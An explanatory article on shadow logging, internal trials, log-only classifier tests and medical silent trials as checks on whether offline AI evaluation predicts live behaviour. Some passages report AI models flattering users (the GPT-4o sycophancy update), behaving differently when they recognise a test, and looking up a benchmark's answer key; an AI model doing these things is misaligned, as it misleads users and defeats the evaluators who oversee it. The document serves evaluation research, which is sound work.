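# Shadow logging and limited internal use as checks on whether offline AI evaluation predicts live behaviour

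## What offline evaluation is supposed to predict

Shadow logging and limited internal use are two ways to check, before an AI model is released to the public, whether its test results predict how it will behave after release. In shadow logging, the model answers real requests, and the developer records the answers without showing them to the people who asked. In limited internal use, a small group of the developer's staff uses the unreleased model under observation.

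Shadow logging and limited internal use both check the predictions developers make from offline evaluations. In an offline evaluation, the developer gives the model a fixed set of prompts or tasks, away from real users, and scores its responses. The developer then uses the score to predict live behaviour, meaning what the model will do when real users depend on its answers and how often it will fail them. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice on 2 of 1,000 medical test questions. The rate among real users who ask about their health may be far lower, because the test writers chose hard questions, or higher, because they never thought of the kind of question the model answers badly.

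Offline evaluation publicly failed to predict live behaviour in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, began flattering users, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's offline evaluations had generally looked good and that a trial with a small number of users had gone well. However, none of the evaluations used in the launch decision tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the cost of honest or useful answers. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls the general problem an "evaluation gap" and applies the term both to what models can do and to how they tend to behave.

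### Why a score may not carry over

The prompts in an offline evaluation may differ from the ones users send. Evaluation teams write or collect prompts with particular failures in mind, so a test set contains many prompts where the team expects trouble and few elsewhere. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), describes two problems with this. The set can be too narrow to include the uses that provoke a failure, and deliberately choosing difficult cases distorts any rate the team measures on it.

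OpenAI's own figures show how large the distortion is. Its test set consists of real user prompts that drew bad answers from earlier models. On that set, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content in 16.9% of cases and disallowed sexual content in 6.7%. In live ChatGPT traffic, sexual violations were more common than violent ones, at 110.2 and 13.7 per 100,000 answers. The test rate was about 1,200 times the live rate for violent content and about 60 times for sexual content, so no single conversion factor would have corrected both. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, the model's failure rate was 0.0% on the test set, but it failed 11.4 times per 100,000 answers in live use.

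Collecting more prompts solves only part of this problem. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that what a user types next depends on the model's last answer, the interface and the user's current task. A record of past conversations is therefore not enough to establish what future ones will look like. The paper accepts that a narrow, bounded workflow may support a defensible estimate, but this is harder for an open-ended chatbot.

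A model's surroundings may also differ between test and use. In a product, the model works with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), tools, and serving software that handles requests and answers. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model and organise its work. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than 2 percentage points. The third, which splits a question among several model calls and merges the results, lowered it by 7.3 points, largely because the splitting step left the multiple-choice options out of most of the calls. The effect of this scaffold also varied by model. On the same sycophancy questions, it made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. So changing the surroundings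 often makes little difference, but a developer can't tell in advance which models it will affect, or in which direction.

Serving software can cause failures unrelated to the model itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces weeks of degraded answers from its Claude models in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In the spring of 2026, three product changes lowered the quality of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, though the model weights did not change, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). A test of the weights alone could not have found these faults, and a shadow run could have found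 them only if it used the same software as the real product.

Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave worse once it has users. Recognition can also change what a test measures. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that identifies a benchmark and looks up the answer key, so its score partly reflects skill at web research.

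*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that inserting or deleting thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues tried a similar intervention on open-weight reasoning models and saw small effects at most. The review also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who report that models which mention the test often behave more safely. If recognising a test does change behaviour, offline evaluation would probably overstate how safely a model will behave in live use.

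### Stress tests and forecasts

Developers use evaluations for two purposes, and the mismatches above matter much more for one than for the other.

One purpose of offline evaluation is to find out what a model can be made to do. A red team (people who attack a model on purpose to expose its weaknesses) may spend days trying to get it to give instructions for making a weapon. The prompts can be artificial, because one success proves that the failure is possible even if no ordinary user would type that prompt. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore keeps targeted evaluations and red-teaming for severe failures that are very rare in normal traffic.

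The other purpose is to forecast how often the model will fail in ordinary use. Because the result is a rate, the prompts have to resemble real ones in their proportions as well as their content. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was a failure in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. According to OpenAI, the safety evaluations that could block a launch at the time were mostly about harm by malicious users.

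Shadow logging and internal use can validate only forecasts of how often a behaviour will occur in live use. A stress test is meant to show which failures are possible, so there is no live rate to compare its result with. If a model resists every attack in testing and then shows no such failure in a month of traffic, it may be because no capable attacker has tried yet.

### The order of exposure

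A developer can take several steps between a fixed test set and full release, each of which replaces part of the test setting with live conditions.

| Step | Whose requests | Who sees the answers | Do the model's actions take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | The evaluators' | Evaluators and automatic graders | No, or only inside a sealed test environment |
| Replay | Past users', from storage | The developer, but not the people who asked | No; the developer blocks or simulates them |
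| Live shadow run | Current users', copied on arrival | The developer; users see the answers of the model already in service | No; at most the model can read live data |
| Limited internal use | Staff members' own | The staff who asked, and those observing them | Yes, on the developer's own systems |
| Small share of the public | Those of the chosen users | Those users | Yes |
| Full release | Everyone's | Everyone who asks | Yes |

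The candidate is the model under test, and the incumbent is the model serving users during the test. Replay comes before the live shadow run because only the live run needs a connection to the working product.

Few developers go through every stage of testing. The review process that OpenAI described in 2025 went straight from offline evaluations and hands-on checks by internal experts to a trial with a small number of users. Shadow runs are routine elsewhere in machine learning. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) calls them the usual first step of deployment, after which engineers either switch over completely or move traffic across gradually. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes the same sequence, with a "canary release" to a small fraction of traffic after the shadow run, and explains that offline evaluation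 cannot fully predict online behaviour. It cites an interview study by Shankar and colleagues in which practitioners held much the same view.

The table ranks the steps by exposure, but a step with more exposure is not always closer to public use. Staff make real requests and act on the answers, but employees of an AI company ask different things than the public does, so in that respect limited internal use is further from public use than replay is. However, in limited internal use a person reads the candidate's answer and responds to it, which doesn't happen in replay or live shadow runs. In a shadow run, the user's next message is a reply to the incumbent.

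### What validating a forecast involves

A forecast of live behaviour is worth little until someone has compared it with what happened. The comparison has four steps:

1. Forecast the rate of a named failure, for instance 30 per 100,000 answers.
2. Freeze the procedure that produced the forecast, so that nobody can adjust it later.
3. After release, measure the live rate with that same procedure.
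4. Compare the two rates.

The procedure is usually a grader, a model with fixed instructions that labels whether an answer shows the failure. Freezing the grader matters because changing it can look like a change in behaviour. Gringras found that replacing a model-based judge with a simple keyword rule would have altered four of five findings and reversed some of them. In a milder case at OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's old test scores before comparing them with newer models' scores, because the company's graders had changed.

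The four steps test whether a measurement made before release still holds afterward. The frozen grader doesn't have to be correct for this to work. If it misses half of all failures, it will miss roughly half in both the forecast and live traffic, and the two numbers will still agree. People have to check separately, by reading answers, whether the grader captures the harm they care about.

Williams and colleagues judge their forecasts by three standards, which are worth keeping apart because a method can meet one and fail another.

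The most basic goal is taxonomy coverage, which means that no important kind of misbehaviour turns up after release that was missing from the list drawn up beforehand. The GPT-4o update failed this test because its launch process didn't measure sycophancy, so there was no predicted sycophancy rate to check against live behaviour.

For failures already on the list, a forecast can aim to predict whether the candidate will fail more or less often than the incumbent, the model already in service. Release decisions often depend on this comparison, since the alternative to releasing the candidate is usually to keep the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent fails 20 times per 100,000 answers, the forecast for the candidate is 30, and the live rate turns out to be 90. The forecast correctly predicted a rise, and a developer who held back the release because of it would have been right to do so.

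Predicting the rate itself is harder, and by that standard the same forecast was off by a factor of three. Williams and colleagues measure such errors by dividing the larger of the two rates by the smaller, so a forecast three times too high counts the same as one three times too low. For rare failures this makes more sense than subtraction, because an error of 10 per 100,000 is trivial if the true rate is 1,000 per 100,000 but serious if it is 1. They regard an accurate rate as the most demanding of the three standards, and one that also gives the right direction. That holds when the change is large. When the change is small, an accurate forecast can still get the direction wrong, though the mistake matters little. For example, if the incumbent's rate is 20, a forecast of 19 is close to a live rate of 21 but predicts a fall when the rate rose.

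### Where shadow running came from

The idea of testing a new system on real activity without users seeing it is older than language models. Before Facebook opened its chat service to some 70 million people in 2008, its engineers ran a "dark launch" in which ordinary Facebook pages connected to the chat servers, looked up who was online and simulated sending messages, without displaying anything on the screen (Facebook, 2008). This tested whether the servers could cope with the load, but because the messages were simulated, it could not show how the system would handle what people actually wrote.

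Copying live requests closes that gap. *Production-Driven Patch Generation and Validation* (2016), on automatic repair of running software, defines a "shadow application" as an isolated duplicate that receives the same requests as the live application and can read its database but not write to it. The paper argues, as AI developers now do, that user traffic contains far more situations, and far more varied values, than any test suite. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run large services, calls the practice "traffic teeing": the new version gets a copy of each request, and engineers discard its responses or compare them with those of the version in service. Limited internal use also has a precedent in software. *Continuous Integration, Delivery and Deployment* (2017), a review of release practice, mentions that Facebook gave new versions to its own employees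 first.

Comparing outputs became harder when the method moved to language models. An engineer who copies traffic to a new billing program can often check automatically whether it returns the same figure as the old one. Two chatbots will word almost every answer differently, and most of the differences are harmless, so the comparison needs a grader and a definition of failure.

Replay differs from the software pattern in its timing, because the candidate answers requests that arrived days or months earlier. It still counts as shadow logging here because the requests come from real users, and the developer keeps the answers without showing them to those users. OpenAI feeds past conversations to an unreleased model and calls this deployment simulation. When an answer depends on something outside the conversation, such as a web page, file or database, that source may have changed since the user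 asked. The developer then has to reconstruct it or accept that the candidate is answering in slightly different circumstances.

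## Running a model on live requests without showing its answers

In a live shadow run the developer has little to reconstruct, because the candidate answers at almost the same moment as the incumbent and can look up the same web pages and records. Suppose a customer asks a shop's online assistant to refund a pair of shoes. The shop's gateway, the program that takes in requests, gives her message an identifier and copies it. The original goes to the incumbent, whose answer she sees, and the copy goes to the candidate, which answers in the background. Logging software stores both answers under the same identifier, and days later the developer compares them, along with thousands of other pairs. tianpan.co's *the shadow deploy that proved nothing when parallel calls miss the conversation* (2026) points out that the run doesn't show how the conversation would have continued after the candidate's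 answer.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells this arrangement as a feature. According to its *Shadow tests*, the developer chooses a production model to test against, and the service either logs the candidate's responses or discards them. Discarding them makes sense if the developer only wants to know whether a new server is fast and stable.

Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that more than 75% of the company's critical online uses of machine learning include shadow testing. The automatic version mainly checks whether the candidate model's predictions have drifted, and teams with more complicated needs can write their own checks.

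For language models, tianpan.co's *Shadow Traffic for AI Systems*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends storing the request, both answers, the time and cost of each, and enough detail about the request to sort the results later. Sorting matters because an average can hide poor results on one kind of task. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), which concerns software that decides how to handle each incoming task, warns that a new policy may help with research tasks and harm document work while looking fine overall.

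### Keeping the candidate from acting

The customer should get her answer as quickly as she would have without the test. If the gateway waited for both models, a slow candidate would delay the reply, and if both ran on the same machines, the copied requests could take capacity from the real ones. Developers therefore give the candidate its own machines, or start it only after the incumbent has replied. This makes the candidate's response times harder to interpret, because it may run faster on lightly loaded machines than it would when serving everyone.

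The candidate also must not change anything. If both models could issue refunds and send emails, the customer would get two refunds and two confirmation emails. So the developer lets the candidate read the shop's records but not write to them. When it tries to issue a refund or send an email, the software logs the attempt and blocks it.

When a shadow run blocks a candidate model's actions, it can't show what would have happened after them. A real refund request might fail because the card has expired, and a good assistant would then offer another way to pay the customer back. In a shadow run, the candidate either stops at the blocked refund or receives a made-up confirmation and continues as if the refund had gone through. For an agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps), everything after the first blocked action is therefore untested or dependent on a simulation.

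If the candidate starts after the incumbent has finished, it may find the shoes already refunded and answer that nothing is left to do. The comparison would count this as a disagreement, or even an error, although the candidate read the records correctly. To avoid this, the developer has to give the candidate the records as they stood when the request arrived.

Engineers who control networks face the same difficulty and estimate the consequences they cannot observe. In the procedure set out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the live controller does not carry out the candidate's proposed action, and a separate model predicts the penalty that action would have incurred. The risk score is this penalty minus the predicted penalty for the action the controller took, so a positive score means that the candidate's choice looks worse. The score depends on the accuracy of the penalty model,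 which is probably least reliable when the candidate proposes something the live system has never done.

Without such an estimate, a shadow log shows only what the candidate would have chosen. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) describes a system that chooses an outside provider for each request. In two incidents, the live system kept sending requests to a failing provider, while the candidate recommended switching to another. No requests went to the other provider, so nobody knows whether it would have handled them, although the recommendation looks sensible. The paper presents these records as an illustration of the method, not a full experiment.

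### What software can count and what someone has to judge

Software can measure crashes, delay and cost without assessing the quality of the answers. It can also check format, such as whether an answer meant for another program has all the required fields. These checks are more informative on live traffic than on a fixed test set. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends shadow traffic because it brings real prompt lengths and real batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), which affect both speed and the numerical results.

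*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) gives some idea of which faults need live conditions to show up. It tested upgrades to the components of AI systems in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and then in shadow mode. In each run of the experiment, the shadow stage found on average 17 cases of drift from policy that the sandbox had missed, and 8 cases of unstable retrying, a fault the sandbox never caught. But the sandbox found every case in which an upgrade made the system worse at recovering from errors, and most of the stalls, so shadow runs don't replace sandbox testing.

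Disagreement is easy to count if the models choose from a short list, such as "allow" or "block". Chatbots' answers almost always differ in wording, so tianpan.co suggests automatic format checks on all pairs of answers, a cheap measure of similarity in meaning on 10–20% of them, a comparison by a grader on a few per cent, and human review on less than 1%. These shares are one practitioner's rule of thumb, but it makes sense to judge only a sample because copying traffic is much cheaper than judging it. A developer who grades 2% of pairs needs 500,000 requests to get 10,000 graded pairs.

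When the two models disagree, a reviewer knows where to look but not which model is right. Both models may also give the same wrong answer, which a reviewer who reads only the disagreements will miss. Somebody has to judge the quality of the answers directly because, unlike in many of medicine's silent trials, no later outcome reveals the right answer.

Those judgements are less informative if the developer reports ties and wins together. LiteLLM, a company whose software routes requests among models, offers a shadow test in which a grader compares the router's answers with those of the current model. In Lo, *Shadow Evaluations*, the result is one number, the share of answers on which the router matched or beat the current model. A score of 90% would mean the router did worse on 10% of requests, but it could have done better on 40% or on none.

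### Comparing the models request by request

An invented example shows the advantage of giving both models the same requests. Suppose a developer grades both models' answers to 10,000 requests. The incumbent fails on 200 and the candidate on 170, including 120 on which both fail.

| | Candidate succeeds | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent succeeds | 9,750 | 50 |
| Incumbent fails | 80 | 120 |

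The 9,750 requests that both models handled well and the 120 that both got wrong don't help to decide which model is better. The evidence lies in the 130 requests on which only one failed, 80 for the incumbent and 50 for the candidate. If the models were equally good, these 130 should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that by squaring the difference between the two counts and dividing by their sum:

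(80 − 50)² / (80 + 50) = 900 / 130 ≈ 6.9

A value at least this large would come up by chance about 9 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.009), so the candidate probably fails less often.

Suppose instead the developer had sent 10,000 requests to the incumbent and a different 10,000 to the candidate, and had again seen 200 and 170 failures. One set of requests might have been harder. The usual unpaired test allows for this and gives p ≈ 0.12, which most researchers would not count as evidence of a difference. To match the strength of the paired result at the same failure rates, the developer would need about 28,000 requests for each model.

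Pairing helps here because the models tend to fail on the same requests. If their failures were unrelated, both models would fail on only about 3 requests, and the paired test would do no better than the unpaired one. Two versions of one model probably share many failures, so pairing should help most with routine upgrades.

A live shadow run doesn't always give the candidate and the baseline the same requests. *PEAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for improving an online shop's search results. When the system replays old requests, it gives the same ones to both and compares the results pair by pair. In its live shadow stage, the two receive separate streams of copied requests, so their results can't be paired this way.

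Even with pairing, the calculation assumes that requests are independent and that the grader's labels are correct. One customer who sends the same awkward question 20 times can distort the result, and a grader biased towards the candidate's style will produce a convincing but false improvement. Language models also add some randomness, since the same model may answer a request well once and badly the next time. Running the incumbent twice on a sample of requests shows how much disagreement to expect from this randomness alone.

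A small p-value also does not settle whether to release the candidate. In the example, the plausible reduction runs from about 8 to 52 failures per 10,000 requests, and a reduction near the low end may be too small to justify switching. The 50 requests that only the candidate failed are also worth reading closely, because some failures are more serious than others. If the incumbent's 80 failures were clumsy wording and the candidate's 50 included dangerous medical advice, the candidate would be worse despite failing less often.

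### Log-only trials of safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a model that reads requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. Before turning on blocking, a developer can run the classifier on live traffic and log what it would have blocked. This trial is simpler than a shadow run of a chatbot because the classifier outputs a verdict or a score, so nobody has to compare two pieces of prose. Its main purpose is to measure how often the classifier would have blocked harmless requests.

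Anthropic published such a trial in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Its Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran a new version on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A low-compute check on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, covered every conversation and passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier that needs more compute. Together they flagged 0.05% of requests, while the original 2025 system had refused 0.38%.

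The 50 flagged requests per 100,000 include genuine attempts to get weapons information as well as harmless questions. The rate of wrongly blocked requests is therefore at most 50 per 100,000, and someone has to read the flagged conversations to find the actual rate. The flag rate also doesn't measure how many attacks would get through. To test that, red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the system and found one high-risk weakness.

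The paper also allows a rough comparison between offline and live refusal rates. For two earlier versions of the classifier, the researchers set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. In their first week of live service, these versions refused 0.073% and 0.038% of requests. The offline rate was too high by factors of about 1.4 and 2.6. These errors are far smaller than the 60-fold and 1,200-fold gaps between OpenAI's difficult test prompts and its live traffic, probably because WildChat consists of ordinary conversations. But two systems with the same offline rate differed almost twofold in service, which is a good reason to run a log-only trial even when the offline data look realistic. Both classifiers were already blocking requests when the live rates were measured, so the comparison tests the offline figure but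 not the accuracy of a shadow run.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports both offline and shadow results from a much smaller deployment, in which an automatic checker reviewed the output of a working AI agent. In offline tests, the checker caught all six faulty outputs and raised no false alarms on four sound ones. On its first day in shadow mode, one of its rules wrongly flagged a repeated star-rating field as a sign of fabricated text, though about ten content sources legitimately shared that field. If blocking had been switched on, the false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers corrected the rule the same day, and the checker then flagged nothing for 26 days.

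The offline test gave the same score before and after the correction, so it did not distinguish the faulty version from the repaired one. Four sound examples are too few to detect false alarms reliably, because a checker that wrongly flagged half of all sound outputs would still pass all four one time in 16. The 26 quiet days are good evidence that the false alarm was gone, but they can't show that the checker catches real faults, because there may have been none to catch.

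Reviewers have to look at what a classifier let through to learn what it missed. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes how the delivery company DoorDash did this when testing an outside service for detecting offensive images. For two weeks, DoorDash sent every image through the service, and staff reviewed the flagged images and a sample of the unflagged ones. DoorDash rejected the service because it flagged too many harmless images. It then chose another model, partly because that model did much better on a test set that included the images the first service had misjudged. That comparison favoured the replacement, since almost any other model would look better on images selected because the first one got them wrong. For its voice moderation system, DoorDash ran the classifier on all calls with automatic action switched off until reviewers found the results reliable.

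### What companies have published

Engineering pages from DoorDash, GitHub and Uber all describe shadow runs or something close to them, but none gives both an offline forecast and a shadow result for the same system. Pereira reports that the image service had a "significant" false positive rate but doesn't give the number or say what DoorDash had expected. Jiang and Upadhyaya (2026), in *Fighting Fraud at Scale*, explain how DoorDash tests new fraud rules on recorded requests and then in shadow mode, where it records each rule's result alongside the actual decision. The company can see how often a rule would have fired, which customers it would have affected and whether it duplicates an existing rule. They write that live traffic exposes unusual cases and data problems that offline tests rarely reveal, but they give no figures.

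GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* describes a model that detects passwords left in the code customers store on GitHub. The model did reasonably well in offline tests but failed badly in some customers' repositories (the collections of files that make up a project) during a private trial, where it performed poorly on unusual file types. Customers saw these failures, so the trial was a limited release, not a shadow run. GitHub later rescanned some repositories with an improved version without affecting users, and false alarms fell by 94% in some cases. These scans covered stored code, so they were more like replay than a live shadow run.

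A separate post, GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production*, reports 95% fewer false alarms on an offline dataset. The two posts describe different work, so the 94% figure does not confirm the 95% as a forecast. GitHub used the offline result to justify moving to an online experiment, and the post gives no live rate to compare with it.

The online shop's search system offers a different comparison, between shadow results and what happened once customers saw the new search rankings. In the shadow stage, a model estimated how many orders each ranking would produce. Wang and colleagues follow two changes through to live use:

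| | Estimated orders, shadow run | Observed orders, short live test | Orders per daily user, longer live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | +45.9% | +15.5% | +2.7% |
| Change B | +61.6% | +29.8% | +2.2% |

The columns measure different things, so the shrinking percentages don't show how much the shadow run overstated the effects. The paper compares only the direction, which was right both times. The two changes did not keep the same order, though. B led in the shadow run and the short test but finished slightly behind A in the longer one, by a gap small enough to be noise.

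These two changes were among the successes. In another task, the team ran 245 experimental groups in shadow mode and promoted eight candidates, only one of which produced a significant gain in the longer live test. A candidate could advance only if the whole confidence interval for its effect was above zero. With 95% intervals, about six of 245 groups would pass by chance even if none of the changes had an effect, so several of the eight may not have been improvements. A developer who tries many variants in shadow mode can guard against this by rerunning the candidates that pass on fresh traffic before any user sees them.

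## Silent trials in medicine, where the true outcome arrives later

In a silent trial, the medical form of a live shadow run, a model scores current patients and researchers store the scores without showing them to the clinicians treating those patients. Weeks or months later, the researchers look up what happened to each patient and count how often the model was right. If the model predicts heart attacks, for example, they can check which patients had one, whereas when two chatbots disagree, someone has to judge which answer was better. Hospitals also call a silent trial a silent evaluation, shadow trial or shadow evaluation, according to *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025).

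The diagnosis or event becomes known whether or not anyone saw the model's score. Researchers can therefore calculate the same measure of accuracy on old records and on new patients to see whether the offline result still holds. Because nobody acted on the scores, the model can't have influenced the outcomes.

The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

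### A kidney model that failed on new patients

In some infants a kidney swells because urine doesn't drain from it properly, a condition called hydronephrosis. The swelling often goes away, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years to find out which children these are, and may add tests that involve radiation and catheters. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model meant to identify obstructed kidneys from ultrasound images, which could spare some children the extra tests.

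The team had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children, including 187 scans of obstructed kidneys. On a random fifth of these data, the model reached an AUC of 0.90. From August to December 2020, researchers ran it silently on 523 scans from 150 current patients, and the AUC was 0.50. At the cutoff the team had chosen, the model classed every scan as showing an obstructed kidney, which was correct for 136 scans and wrong for the other 387.

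The table tracks the model's sensitivity and specificity through the repair. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flags, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it does not flag.

| Version of the model | Test data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
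| Age and side of the kidney added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added, image files converted | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| As above, retrained on both earlier datasets | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The researchers suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, with a mean age of 35 weeks compared with 61, and a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% compared with 36%). The images also looked different, although both sets had been cropped and adjusted in the same way. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When they converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.85, or 0.84 without the age and side information.

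The file format therefore caused nearly all of the drop in performance. Kwong and colleagues don't explain why it mattered so much, but JPEG compression alters fine detail in ways people rarely notice, and the model had presumably come to rely on the altered detail. The random fifth of the original data could not have revealed this, because those images were JPEGs too. Like the infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025, the fault was in the system around the model, and it appeared only when the researchers connected the model to the hospital's current images.

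*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) cites the case and suggests that comparing the patient populations beforehand could have saved time. That comparison would have found the differences in age and side, which explained little of the failure. Comparing a few image files from each source would have been more useful.

Kwong and colleagues summarise the recovery as an AUC of 0.85 to 0.91 across two silent datasets. The 0.85 comes from the data they used to find and fix the fault, so only the 0.91 is an independent result. It comes from a second silent trial with 711 scans of 202 children and is good evidence that the repair worked, though only 75 of the scans, from 28 children, were of obstructed cases. Only six of those 75 scans were of girls. The model caught all six, but a model that missed a quarter of such cases would still catch all six about 18% of the time.

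The AUC also does not show a loss that would matter in a clinic, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients, and a doctor needs a cutoff. In the second silent trial the AUC matched the original offline figure, yet the model wrongly flagged 46% of unobstructed kidneys, compared with 31% offline. Part of this increase is a trade-off, since the final version also caught more of the obstructed kidneys. *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, a study of more than 17,000 patients in hospital with COVID-19, reports the opposite error, in which a model misses patients who need treatment. Its model for predicting who would need dialysis had an AUC of 0.928 but found only 37% of those patients.

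### How often offline accuracy carries over

*Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford model that predicts whether an expensive genetic test for blood cancers will find a harmful mutation. The team trained it on 3,472 past orders for the test. Its AUC did not fall on new cases (0.77, compared with 0.76 on past ones), although an update to the hospital's records system had changed the names of some medicines and the laboratory had added genes to the test. The 95% interval for the new cases is 0.66 to 0.87, so a moderate fall is still possible.

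A silent trial at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, had a less reassuring result. Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, used data from each heart patient's first day in hospital to predict whether the child would stay longer than three days. The model was right in 88% of 302 test cases, but in 77.6% of the 1,052 admissions in the six-month silent trial.

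Rigny and colleagues call the silent results consistent with the offline ones, which seems generous. The error rate nearly doubled, from 12% to 22.4%, and with samples of this size, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Based on the published rates, short stays, which the model got wrong more often, were probably more common in the silent trial than in the test data, but that would account for only a point or two of the ten-point increase. The model may still be useful, depending on what the hospital wants to do with the prediction, but a bed manager who relied on the offline figure would see almost twice as many wrong predictions as expected.

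Three studies can't establish how large the drop usually is. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and found that strong results on past data often did not persist in new settings. But only a few of the 18 were silent trials. Hospitals may also be more likely to publish a dramatic failure or a clear success than an unremarkable result.

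A 2026 review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues, published in *Nature Health*, found wide variation in how researchers ran the trials and what they measured. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), some trials relied on measures with little clinical use, and others reported the bare minimum, with no detail on how the model performed in a clinical setting. El Arab and colleagues note that the review also found inconsistent terminology and no formal guidance for such trials. Such uneven reporting would make it hard to pool the trials to estimate a typical drop in accuracy.

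### When the outcome is slow or missing

A patient's length of stay is known within days or weeks, but other outcomes can take years. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a model at Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital, that scores the day's cardiology outpatients every morning for their risk of an unplanned admission or death within two years. The model runs in silent mode, and its scores go into the hospital's records. A full check on any patient takes two years, and by then the hospital may have changed its treatments or want a newer model.

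Researchers sometimes run the model silently but don't wait for the outcomes. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such study in seven NHS hospital organisations in Greater Manchester. The software can detect 124 different findings on a chest X-ray, and the researchers wanted to know which ones should move an X-ray to the front of the queue. They ran it in shadow mode on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested in June and July 2024, and separately on past X-rays of 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer.

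| Findings that trigger priority | Share of the 1,282 cancers flagged | Share of the 13,802 shadow X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The clinicians chose the set of 32, which catches about five more cancers in every hundred than the set of 18 and marks twice as many X-rays as urgent. The shadow run was well suited to measuring that extra work because the X-rays came from the patients the software would serve.

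Bramley and colleagues did not establish who in the shadow group had cancer, so their trial did not test accuracy in the way the kidney trial did. They assumed that 1% had cancer, in line with earlier studies, and took the share of cancers caught from the older group. On that basis they estimate that 99.95% of the X-rays the software leaves unflagged show no cancer. If only 1% of patients have cancer, even software that flagged X-rays at random would score 99%.

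The 95.9% is probably a little optimistic, because the team chose the findings and measured their performance on the same cases. It also excludes cancers on X-rays where the original radiologist reported nothing abnormal, so it doesn't measure whether the software would find cancers that radiologists miss. The regional cancer registry, which identified the past cases, could in principle also supply the missing diagnoses for the shadow group.

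In other cases, researchers learn the outcome for only some patients. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Confirming the disease takes an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much, and doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease. The model's accuracy among those patients is a poor guide to its accuracy among everyone who has an electrocardiogram, because the disease is rarer in that larger group. A silent trial on the larger group would still lack outcomes for patients who never had an echocardiogram, unless the researchers paid for extra scans.

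### When treatment changes the outcome

In a silent trial, the model doesn't influence treatment, but clinicians still treat patients. Suppose a model warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A nurse who hasn't seen the warning notices the same signs, and the patient gets antibiotics in time to prevent it. The records show no sepsis, so the researchers count a correct warning as a false alarm.

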